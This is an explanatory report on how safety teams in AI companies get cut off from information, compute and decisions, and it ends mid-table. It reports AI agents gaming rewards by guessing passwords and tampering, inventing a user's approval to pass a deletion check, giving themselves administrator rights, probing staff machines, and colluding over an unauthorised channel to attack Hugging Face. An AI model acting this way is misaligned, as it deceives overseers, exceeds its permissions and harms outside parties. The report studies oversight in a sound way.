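# How safety teams become isolated inside AI companies, and what has been tried to prevent it

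## Safety teams in AI companies and what isolates them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A safety team is a group inside an AI company whose main task is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its models. Outside bodies do some of this work, but much of the testing still happens within the companies, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. What the public can learn about a new model's dangers therefore depends a good deal on what these teams can see and do.

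AI companies have to ship products, guard secrets and ration expensive processors, and any of these pressures can cut a safety team off from the people who build the models. A safety team is isolated when it lacks the information, computing power or say in decisions that its task requires. These requirements vary between teams because "safety" covers several quite different jobs.

### Five kinds of safety work

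Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend, and to find out when it does not. One of their tasks is auditing a model's behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. The accompanying report of test results, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes an automated audit of Mythos 5.1. A second AI model investigated it in about 4,100 sessions, drawn from some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios, and a third model scored Mythos 5.1's behaviour on several dozen scales.

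Other staff test for dangerous capabilities, such as skills that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a partner organisation gave five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. They wanted to learn whether a generalist with a model can match a specialist. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would be impossible without the model.

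Safeguards teams build the protections around a released product. Anthropic (2026) outlines four layers on its safety policy page, in an outline first written in 2024: rules on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a quick response when someone gets around the other layers. A typical job in the last layer is to retrain the filter on a newly discovered trick and test it again.

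Responsible-AI or ethics work deals with unfair or biased treatment of a model's users or the people its answers are about. For example, a team might ask the model questions whose answers aren't in the text provided but which a stereotype would suggest, and count how often it gives the stereotyped answer. The Mythos 5.1 card includes a test like this and another for political even-handedness.

The remaining kind of team prepares for the effects of AI on society. Anthropic's *Research* page lists an Economic Research team and a Societal Impacts team alongside more technical groups. For one report, the company sampled Claude usage hour by hour to see when people use it and what they produce.

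Whether restricting access to unfinished models isolates a team depends on the team's work. An economist counting conversations does not need that access, but an alignment researcher needs it for most of their work.

### One model from plan to release

A model goes through roughly five stages before its public release, and safety researchers need something different at each. Mythos 5.1 is a useful example because Anthropic has published a good deal about its later stages.

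In the planning stage, before any training starts, the company chooses a design (the "architecture"), the data and the training methods. Some of these choices determine what anyone will be able to observe later. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read that text for signs of trouble. They would lose this evidence if a new design moved the reasoning out of readable text, so they need to see the proposed design, run small trials of it, and raise objections while it is still easy to change. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has been assessing the safety and monitorability of major algorithmic changes before using them to train its next model, and has delayed the start of training from November 2026 to January. In The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, three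 safety researchers whom OpenAI later fired describe warning colleagues, at about this stage, about possible designs that could speed up progress while making the systems harder to understand or control.

**Training.** The model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards the successes. Engineers save copies of the model at different points in training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots").

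Early in the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5.1, staff reading through attempts noticed that some tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. The grading favoured attempts in which the model guessed common passwords such as "admin" or, in extreme cases, created new access keys for itself. Anthropic then built a separate test from tasks without this flaw. Every Claude model in the comparison guessed at passwords every time, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in around 20% of attempts. An audit of all the computer-use tasks in training found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it easy. The company took those tasks out of future runs until it could improve them.

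To catch this, the staff had to read the training tasks and the attempts, and they needed enough processor time for further tests. Somebody also needed the authority to remove tasks from the training mix. A team that saw only the finished model would have found that it guessed passwords but had little idea why. Decisions at this stage can also be much larger. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

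Testers often need a different version of the model from the one customers will get. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, testers learn little about its knowledge of them, so Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" checkpoint, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, for several of its biology tests. Anthropic's alignment tests alone produced tens of thousands of transcripts.

Someone then has to interpret the results, because the scores alone are not conclusive. Of three chemistry experts who probed Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it zero. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It matters who makes this judgment because it determines how strict the safeguards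 must be.

**Internal deployment** is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before the public release. A central claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that known or situation-dependent faults in a model's aims are more likely to lead to catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. Inside the company, a model may be writing code and operating internal systems.

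For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use it widely as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's online summary of the model's system card, reports that people from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen lines of testing in parallel. They found no coherent harmful goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A review before internal use is therefore worth having, but researchers also need records of what the model does once colleagues start using it.

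Logs from Fable 5.1 revealed a session in which the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and passed the check by making up a quotation from the user. Anthropic estimates that such workarounds occurred in under 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. Finding events that rare requires access to the logs and the compute to scan them, and responding to them requires the power to tighten permissions.

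The last decision, at release, is who gets the model and with which protections. The researcher has to test the product as customers will use it. Fable 5.1 routes some sensitive requests to older models, and with this routing on, it scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that inform the company's written case for accepting the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires further protections before a model whose risk is too high can be released. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

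### Information, compute and a say in decisions

Safety researchers need the same three things at every stage. They need information about the design, training tasks, checkpoints and logs. They also need compute, the processor time used to train, run and test models. More compute can directly improve detection. After the password episode, Anthropic found that weaker models, given much more processor time and suitable prompts and tools, could spot more of the loopholes that stronger models later find. Finally, researchers need some influence over what happens next, ranging from a hearing at the planning stage to sign-off, the formal approval that a model needs before a further step in training, use or release.

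A team can have any one of these without the others. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed in November 2026 to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI supplies unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and compute, and Apollo publishes two reports. The quoted terms do not include a vote on whether a model is released. Apollo is not a safety team in the sense defined above, but an internal team could easily be in the same position, with plenty of compute but no authority to approve releases.

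A body can also have formal power that takes no compute to use. Anthropic writes that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. A committee that has a veto but no means of testing anything is in a similar position, because its judgement can only be as good as the results other people bring to it.

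Isolation is different from independence, though both suggest distance from the people who build the models. A reviewer is independent when the people whose work they review don't control their reporting line, budget or career. OpenAI's Superalignment team had little independence because it was part of the company. When its co-leader Jan Leike left in 2024, he complained that OpenAI had not put enough computing resources into the problem it worked on, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If he was right, the team was isolated without being independent.

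METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is close to the opposite case. Its staff work for METR rather than Anthropic, but Anthropic has agreed to give them "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems. The Wall Street Journal reports that this access excludes model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. So METR is independent and mostly well informed, but it lacks some information at the planning stage, when a model's design can still change.

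Making a safety team less isolated can also make it less independent. A researcher who joins the team that trains the model will learn far more about it, but may end up reporting to the person whose work most needs checking.

### How far to trust the evidence

Much of what is publicly known about isolation comes from people with a stake in how it is portrayed. Company documents are the most detailed source and in places surprisingly frank, but companies choose what to include. Before publishing the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gave another of its models access to many internal discussions and asked it to check the alignment chapter against them. The model's assessment was favourable, but it noted that staff had grouped one reported incident with two other observations that the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's permission to describe those two and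 that neither was as concerning, which outsiders cannot check.

Policies need a different kind of caution because they describe what a company intends to do. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which could mean a check at every stage or far fewer checks.

Press reports include information that companies leave out, often from staff who will not give their names. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* draws on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, some of whom asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to talk. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* relays an Axios story with more than two dozen sources. Anonymity protects these people, but it also stops readers from judging whether a source witnessed events or heard about them secondhand.

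News outlets repeating a story can also make one source look like several. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, so the two articles amounted to one piece of evidence. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and TNW added a note conceding that it should have asked the company for comment first. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for biological and cyber risks. They disagreed mainly about whether to call that disbanding.

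People who leave can speak under their own names and from direct experience, but they are not a representative sample of staff. Someone who resigns in protest has more reason to publish a letter than someone who leaves for better pay, and those who stay, content or not, mostly keep quiet. Not every protest is about isolation, either. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covers two departures in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions. A count of resignations would include both, though neither complaint, as reported, was about a lack of data or compute.

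Dismissals are even harder to interpret. OpenAI says the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that their safety concerns played no part. The researchers dispute this and say they never got a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. The company's statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach beyond what the researchers' letter describes, but gives no details. The three also fear that their dismissal has discouraged open disagreement among the remaining staff, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

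Field studies, in which an outside researcher interviews or observes staff at several companies by a fixed method, could correct some of this by including people who never resign or call a reporter. But their findings can also be distorted, because a company can choose which researchers to let in, and employees who talk with their employer's permission may speak more guardedly. The work is also slow compared with how fast the industry changes. A researcher who began interviewing OpenAI's Superalignment team when it started in 2023 would have had less than a year before the company dissolved it.

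## Restricted channels, secret projects and need-to-know rules

A company can cut its safety team off from information without anyone meaning to. Suppose a few researchers find a promising new way to train a model, and their manager classes the project as sensitive because a rival would want the method. The project lead draws up an access list of the people already working on it, who then move their documents into a restricted folder and their conversation into a closed chat channel. The safety team has no access to either because its members weren't part of the project when the lead wrote the list.

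A need-to-know rule lets staff see a document, channel or project only if their task requires it. An engineer who needs a particular file can usually name it and explain why. Safety researchers have a harder time because part of their task is to find problems that nobody has noticed yet. They can't easily justify a request for a document before they know roughly what is in it, and the person deciding on the request may not know what would worry them. If a project's existence is also secret, they won't know to ask. For example, a researcher who monitors models by reading their written reasoning won't ask how a new training method affects that reasoning if she has never heard of the method.

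The list tends to grow later, after the builders have settled the design and produced a model that more people have to test and prepare for use.

### Why companies close a project

Companies restrict information for several reasons, and the reason affects who is denied access. The most obvious reason is commercial competition. An AI company can spend months on failed experiments before it finds a better design or training method, and a competitor who learns what worked can skip most of those experiments. The Wall Street Journal describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as one of the company's most closely guarded secrets.

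Spying is a related worry, and a spy may already work at the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the best protection is compartmentalisation, or limiting the number of people who know a thing. He guaranteed that a 1,000-person company where everyone knows every secret would have both a leaker and a spy. He added that some training secrets amount to a one-line equation. An employee can memorise that, so the company can protect it only by limiting how many people learn it.

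Leaks to the press have a similar effect. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, published *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) three weeks after leaving the company. He regularly saw news stories about things OpenAI had not yet announced to its own staff, and he says this outside scrutiny is why it is "a very secretive place". In September 2026, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, claiming that it revealed less of its thinking than earlier models. The safety researchers' concerns were about the same subject. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", and within weeks an OpenAI official announced a leak investigation, according to The Wall Street Journal.

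Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged information from METR's evaluators, as well as model architecture. Customers expect privacy, and a company that shares its lawyers' advice too widely can lose the right to keep it out of court. Anthropic's staff may share other information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to the company's post, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison suggests that Anthropic's own alignment researchers face fewer limits than METR does, though it doesn't show which documents they can open.

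Safety researchers sometimes want secrecy themselves. Anthropic says some information about its safety work would be useful to malicious actors. A finding can also be hazardous because it helps people build more powerful models sooner. In the 2023 interview, Amodei said research into a model's inner workings could in principle have this effect, and that Anthropic might not discuss it if it did. He had also shown only a few people an early memo about scaling up models, a choice partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept early nuclear research secret.

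These motives lead to different access lists. A manager who fears theft wants to limit access to a few trustworthy people, who can include safety researchers. A safety researcher who fears speeding up AI progress wants to keep her findings from the engineers who build models, which separates the safety team from the people whose work it has to understand.

### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes the report, which cited several unnamed people close to the company. Only staff who had been formally admitted to a project, or "read into" it, could get information about it. The system covered o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024, and restricted the sharing of code and data between teams, and even their conversations.

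According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, colleagues needed clearance before they could discuss o1, then code-named "Strawberry", with the people working on it. This rule is important because a researcher who can't open a project's files can still ask a friend on the project what the new model does, and under tenting the friend would have had to decline to answer.

Under OpenAI's restrictions, "you either had everything or nothing", one person told the Financial Times. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. All-or-nothing access is particularly awkward for safety work. If letting someone check the training tasks also means showing them the architecture, the project lead has a reason to refuse or delay. OpenAI later loosened the system, and the same person said that more people were getting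 the parts they needed without the rest. A company that grants access this selectively can show a safety researcher the training tasks and transcripts without revealing the architecture.

Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024, but the clampdown sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to the opening of the Financial Times report in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI says it was investing more broadly in security, not responding to a specific incident. The dates give the company some support, since it developed o1 before DeepSeek's release. In addition, OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek alleged distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, in this case ChatGPT's. Tents do not prevent distillation, because a company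 can collect those answers through the public product.

All four articles draw on the same Financial Times report. French-Owen's account appeared a week later and is independent of it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that he had not seen some of the account's details about OpenAI's internal culture described anywhere else.

French-Owen, who worked on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, could not tell anyone in detail what he was doing, though he doesn't specify whether "anyone" included colleagues. OpenAI employees communicated almost entirely through the chat program Slack, which had "a handful" of workspaces with different permissions, and the company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. Yet much of the company he describes was open. Senior executives regularly joined discussions on Slack. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company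 decided to push for a launch, and when his team asked for experienced ChatGPT engineers, two arrived the next day. OpenAI could be this open in its product teams and still restrict access to a project like o1.

Neither account shows that OpenAI shut a safety team out. SiliconANGLE's summary does not mention whether any safety researchers were inside the o1 tent. French-Owen writes that many people worked on safety and that they focused more on practical risks, such as abuse and biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as power-seeking AI. He reports no case of safety staff being denied access to a channel or document. Strict tenting made collaboration between teams harder in general, so it may also have made some safety work harder, but this is an inference.

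Better evidence from 2026 about a few individuals points the other way. The Wall Street Journal reports that Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link in a Slack channel to an outside proposal against less readable model designs. The channel had two dozen staff, including Chief Scientist Jakub Pachocki. Balesni says he later shared a similar proposal of his own with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. In a statement reprinted by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders say safety debates happen daily and are often "highly critical".

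So at least some safety researchers knew about sensitive design questions and could raise objections with the person in charge of the science. This doesn't show what the rest of the safety staff knew. Two dozen people is a small group in a company that had more than 3,000 employees a year earlier, and a colleague outside the channel might not have known the discussion was happening.

### Three tiers of secrecy at Conjecture

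In 2022, Conjecture, a start-up doing alignment research, published its secrecy rules, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*, but left out its technical security measures. Conjecture uses "infohazard", or information hazard, for a discovery that would help people build more powerful AI sooner, though the word can also mean information that harms whoever hears it. Someone studying how a network learns might make such a discovery by accidentally finding a way to train it faster.

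Conjecture's examples of what staff were to keep secret included code and new techniques. They also included the fact that the company had used, or was even interested in using, an already published technique for faster training, because disclosing this could draw other people's attention to the technique.

Every project gets one of three secrecy levels. An "access document" for each secret or private project lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more widely. One person, the infohazard coordinator, has access to everything. At Conjecture, the coordinator was chief executive Connor Leahy.

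| Level | Who may know | How someone new gets in | How the project becomes more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, always including the coordinator | Members discuss it with the project lead and can object; the coordinator has the last word | Every member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another organisation | A member checks that the person belongs to a named group and tells colleagues about the disclosure | Every member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
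| Public | Anyone | No procedure | Already open |

When a new project starts, the coordinator and the project lead review what information it covers, where that information is already written down, who knows it and who should know it. They then choose a secrecy level. If they choose "secret", they move all existing documents into a restricted folder. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any technical or conceptual project that could conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret by default.

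Starting a project in secret is therefore much easier than opening it up later, because one person can ask for a closed project and any member can then keep it closed. A reader of the policy pointed out that the more people at Conjecture know a secret, the harder it becomes to share it with the whole company, because each of them has a veto.

Conjecture also expected to hide more than necessary, because tracking a hundred separate ideas is difficult and it restricts access to whole projects or code repositories instead. A harmless result that could help a safety researcher elsewhere in the company stays restricted along with the dangerous ones unless the project's members add it to the list of things they may share. Members are also supposed to pass on secret and private information by word of mouth where possible. This leaves fewer written records for a thief to find, but also fewer for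 new colleagues or anyone who later wants to check the work.

The justification is a calculation. If each person has a probability *p* of keeping all the company's secrets, and people slip up independently, the probability that *n* people all keep them is *pⁿ*. For 30 people, this is 74% when *p* is 99%, 21% when it is 95% and only 4% when it is 90%. These values of *p* are illustrations, not measurements. The assumption of independence is also shaky, since a careless culture would affect everyone at once. Still, the formula helps explain why a rule that feels excessive among five people starts to look sensible in a larger company.

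Conjecture acknowledged the drawbacks of secrecy. It wrote that sharing information makes people better at alignment research, that asking many colleagues about one's work "helps a lot", and that managers need information to avoid duplicate projects and see whether people are doing useful work. It also expected secrecy to be lonely, because most employees' social lives consisted of their coworkers and much of that time was spent talking about projects. An isolated or stressed person is more likely to reveal a secret by accident, so the company considered, but did not promise, giving people a mix of secret and open work or adding a trusted friend to a project who would know its outline but not its details.

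Conjecture tells its staff to be especially careful about sharing discoveries with "capabilities engineers", who make models more powerful, and people with executive power. This makes sense if the fear is that they'll use the discovery. But a safety team in a larger company like OpenAI or Anthropic has to persuade these same people to change a design or delay a release, and it can hardly do that while hiding its reasons.

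The policy also includes a rule called "meta-honesty", which also appears in Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* on the company's website. Staff who are asked a direct question should admit that they are following a policy that hides things and explain why, so an outsider at least learns that something is missing. However, staff are also advised to avoid implying that a secret exists and to talk about other work, so the outsider has to think of the right question on their own.

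Readers who commented on the policy worried mostly about delay. One, from Lightcone, warned that consulting trusted outsiders could make a decision take months instead of days. The coordinator could also become a bottleneck, so the commenter suggested deadlines for answering requests: the same day for sharing private information, two days for adding someone to a secret project, and five working days for changing a project's level. Otherwise a team might finish months late because it had waited to show its work to colleagues who could have helped. The commenter also thought a second person should know all the secrets, because a chief executive who alone knows them has nobody to discuss the company's strategy with.

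These are predictions, and Conjecture published the document near the start of a trial, before it had results. The policy shows that a safety organisation can choose to restrict its own channels for what it considers safety reasons. It is not evidence that a safety team inside OpenAI or Anthropic has done the same. Amodei's remark about staying quiet was about what Anthropic might do, and does not indicate that its safety researchers keep findings from colleagues who train models.

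### How much secrecy security requires

The fear of theft is well founded. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that independent researchers found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have let them see the company's code and users' chat logs. The researchers say OpenAI initially disregarded them. Access lists limit the damage when an intruder takes over an employee's account, because the intruder can open only what that employee can. They don't protect against bugs that bypass permissions altogether, and fixing those bugs doesn't restrict safety researchers' access.

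Conjecture's formula also implies that secrets are much harder to keep in a big company. Even if every employee were 99.9% reliable, a secret that everyone knows would have a 37% chance of staying secret among 1,000 people and a 5% chance among 3,000. OpenAI grew from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 people in French-Owen's year there. These companies therefore can't realistically tell every employee everything.

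Security measures differ a good deal in what they hide from colleagues. Besides tenting, OpenAI introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and a "deny-by-default" rule, which stops its internal systems from connecting to the internet without explicit approval. A safety researcher on such a system can still read every transcript but can't easily send it anywhere. The company also keeps some of its most sensitive technology on computers that never go online. She can still study it if she can get into the room and run her tests there.

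These measures are best suited to protecting a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that a thief would have to copy. In 2023 Amodei said that Anthropic could not yet stop a state that made stealing its weights a top priority. Better physical and network security would help against such an attack, and neither requires withholding information from the safety team.

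Tents and closed channels protect ideas by limiting what people know. They are the measures most likely to keep safety staff uninformed, but there is no good substitute for them when the secret is a one-line equation. The useful comparison is therefore between a short access list without safety researchers and a slightly longer one with them. By Conjecture's formula, adding two safety researchers to a project of ten people, all 99% reliable, lowers the chance that everyone keeps the secret from about 90% to about 89%. That is a modest added risk for one project if the two can catch a serious flaw in its design.

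The security risk grows if the same two safety researchers join every project, because they would then know all the company's important secrets and a spy would want their accounts more than almost anyone else's. A company could assign different safety researchers to different projects, but then nobody on the safety team would notice a danger that comes from combining two projects. Managers may also hesitate to include safety researchers because they fear leaks. OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of leaking design information, which they deny.

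One compromise, borrowed from Conjecture's coordinator role, is to let a senior safety researcher see a list of all restricted projects, with a sentence about each, and ask for access to the ones that matter for her work. She could recognize that a project might affect how readable a model's reasoning is without knowing the technical details. Even the list carries some risk. Conjecture considered its own access documents "a minor infosecurity hazard" but kept them because it could not coordinate without them.

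Model architecture is the hardest case. A person familiar with outside evaluators' past dealings with the labs told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read could also be a commercial breakthrough. The builders could keep the design secret and give the safety team a small trial model and a written summary of what reasoning will remain readable. The team could test the trial model, but it would have to take the builders' word that the full-sized one will behave the same way.

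## Late and partial access to the models being built

A safety team can have full permission to examine a model and still get it too late. Testing takes time because the steps have to happen in order. The team prepares tasks, books outside experts, runs the tests, reads the answers and repeats any tests that gave strange results. Someone then decides what the results mean, and if they are bad, the builders need time to change the model or its protections. If the model arrives a week before a fixed launch date, testing can use up the whole week. The team may still find a fault, but fixing it properly would probably delay the launch.

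### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a new set of rules for testing whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed these evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff felt pressured to meet a date that OpenAI's leaders had set, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

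An unnamed representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, described how it had planned for the model to arrive late. In April he agreed with company leaders, including Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team began practice runs a few weeks ahead and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

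The fallback made it easier to act on a bad result, because a tester who got alarming scores three days before the launch would not have had to argue for cancelling it. But it could only help if the earlier version lacked the danger and testers could recognise it within the week. Practice runs speed up testing more than they speed up interpreting the results, and the advisers still had to hurry.

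The representative said the week was enough to complete the tests, but he conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. Nobody quoted in the article claimed that the tests had missed a danger, and employees had expected the model to pass. Both sides agree that the team was rushed, but there is no evidence that OpenAI released something it would otherwise have withheld.

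### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One source familiar with o3's testing told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important" (quoted in Windows Central). All three articles rely on the Financial Times report.

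OpenAI responded that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The response is partly persuasive, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model and grade the answers overnight. The number of days spent testing therefore doesn't show how much testing took place. But the newspaper's sources also said that the tests had become less thorough and that testers lacked resources, and automation alone doesn't address those complaints.

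Automation also helps less with slower kinds of test, such as fine-tuning. Here that means training a copy of the model further on specialised material, such as biology, to find out how dangerous it could become if someone else did the same. Testers have to assemble the data, train the copy and bring in experts to judge it. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, mentions that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gives no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. The missing results are better evidence of partial testing than the number of days spent on testing, since anyone can check the published report.

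A lapse like this may be hard to notice from inside the company. A former OpenAI employee told a freelance journalist in the same month that "details about safety procedures were very siloed" and that they could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it. This is one anonymous account, and the person's job is unknown. If it is typical, a promised test could be skipped without anyone deciding to skip it, because each team might assume another had run it.

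### How far a checkpoint can stand in for the final model

According to the same Financial Times report, OpenAI also ran safety tests on checkpoints it was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Testing a checkpoint can be the right choice, as with the "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's biology tests. But using one to predict how the released model will behave is risky, because behaviour can change a lot in the remaining training.

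In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an attack by its AI agents on another company, Hugging Face. The report distinguishes two models from the same family by their post-training, the later phase of training "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". If so, a checkpoint from before or midway through post-training is weak evidence of how the finished model will act.

The report also shows how behaviour changed during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their computer environment. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data not meant for others, rose sharply. A tester who only counted incidents at an early checkpoint would have predicted the overall rate about right but badly underestimated how serious the incidents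 would become.

OpenAI's phrase "nearly identical" may still be accurate for o3 if very little training followed the checkpoint. The company could settle the question for any model by repeating a sample of the tests on the final version and publishing both sets of scores.

A team that sees only the finished model also misses the training record, which Anthropic used to trace the password guessing in Mythos 5.1 to flawed tasks. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of recorded attempts from training and evaluation. In one, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent was instructed to create a social media post with a particular time stamp, but its interface could not set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed it. The reward made similar behaviour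 more likely in later attempts.

Without these records, staff can forbid the behaviour in the finished model, but they have to guess which other situations might bring it out. According to The Decoder, METR argues that an investigation into a misbehaving agent should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fix would address the cause. In this case the relevant runs were in May and June 2026, and OpenAI did its detailed review only after the attack in July.

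### Models that no release review examines

Most of the testing described so far happens because a company is about to release a model. A model that the company uses only internally may never go through this testing, and one that it later releases may be in internal use for weeks beforehand.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Apollo Research, warned that an AI model with a hidden fault could influence the design of its successors before anyone had reviewed it for release. Companies have their most advanced models before anyone else does, and they have good reason to use them internally, especially for AI research. The report also raised the concern that a company could use such models to accumulate a great deal of power without outsiders noticing. It relied mainly on scenarios, since there was little public evidence at the time about what models did inside companies.

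In July 2026, OpenAI described several incidents, which it rated low in severity, from its internal use of a model built for long tasks. In one, after a computing resource went missing, the model began exploring other machines, including some that belonged to the employee it was working for, and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. After testing a new system, OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited internal access to models of this kind. Neither incident did much damage, but in both the model overstepped while working for the company's own staff.

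OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Only a small number of staff used it, for internal research, so a review tied to public release would not have examined it, however much time the reviewers had. The attack happened while OpenAI was testing the model, not while employees were using it for their own work, but there was no release review in either case. OpenAI now says it will test alignment throughout a model's life, including in models it uses only internally or to train other models.

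### What OpenAI staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's research systems, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

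OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence of what its staff noticed.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An unnamed internal team | An agent using the message board; other cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| June 27 | On-call responders, after a security alert | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
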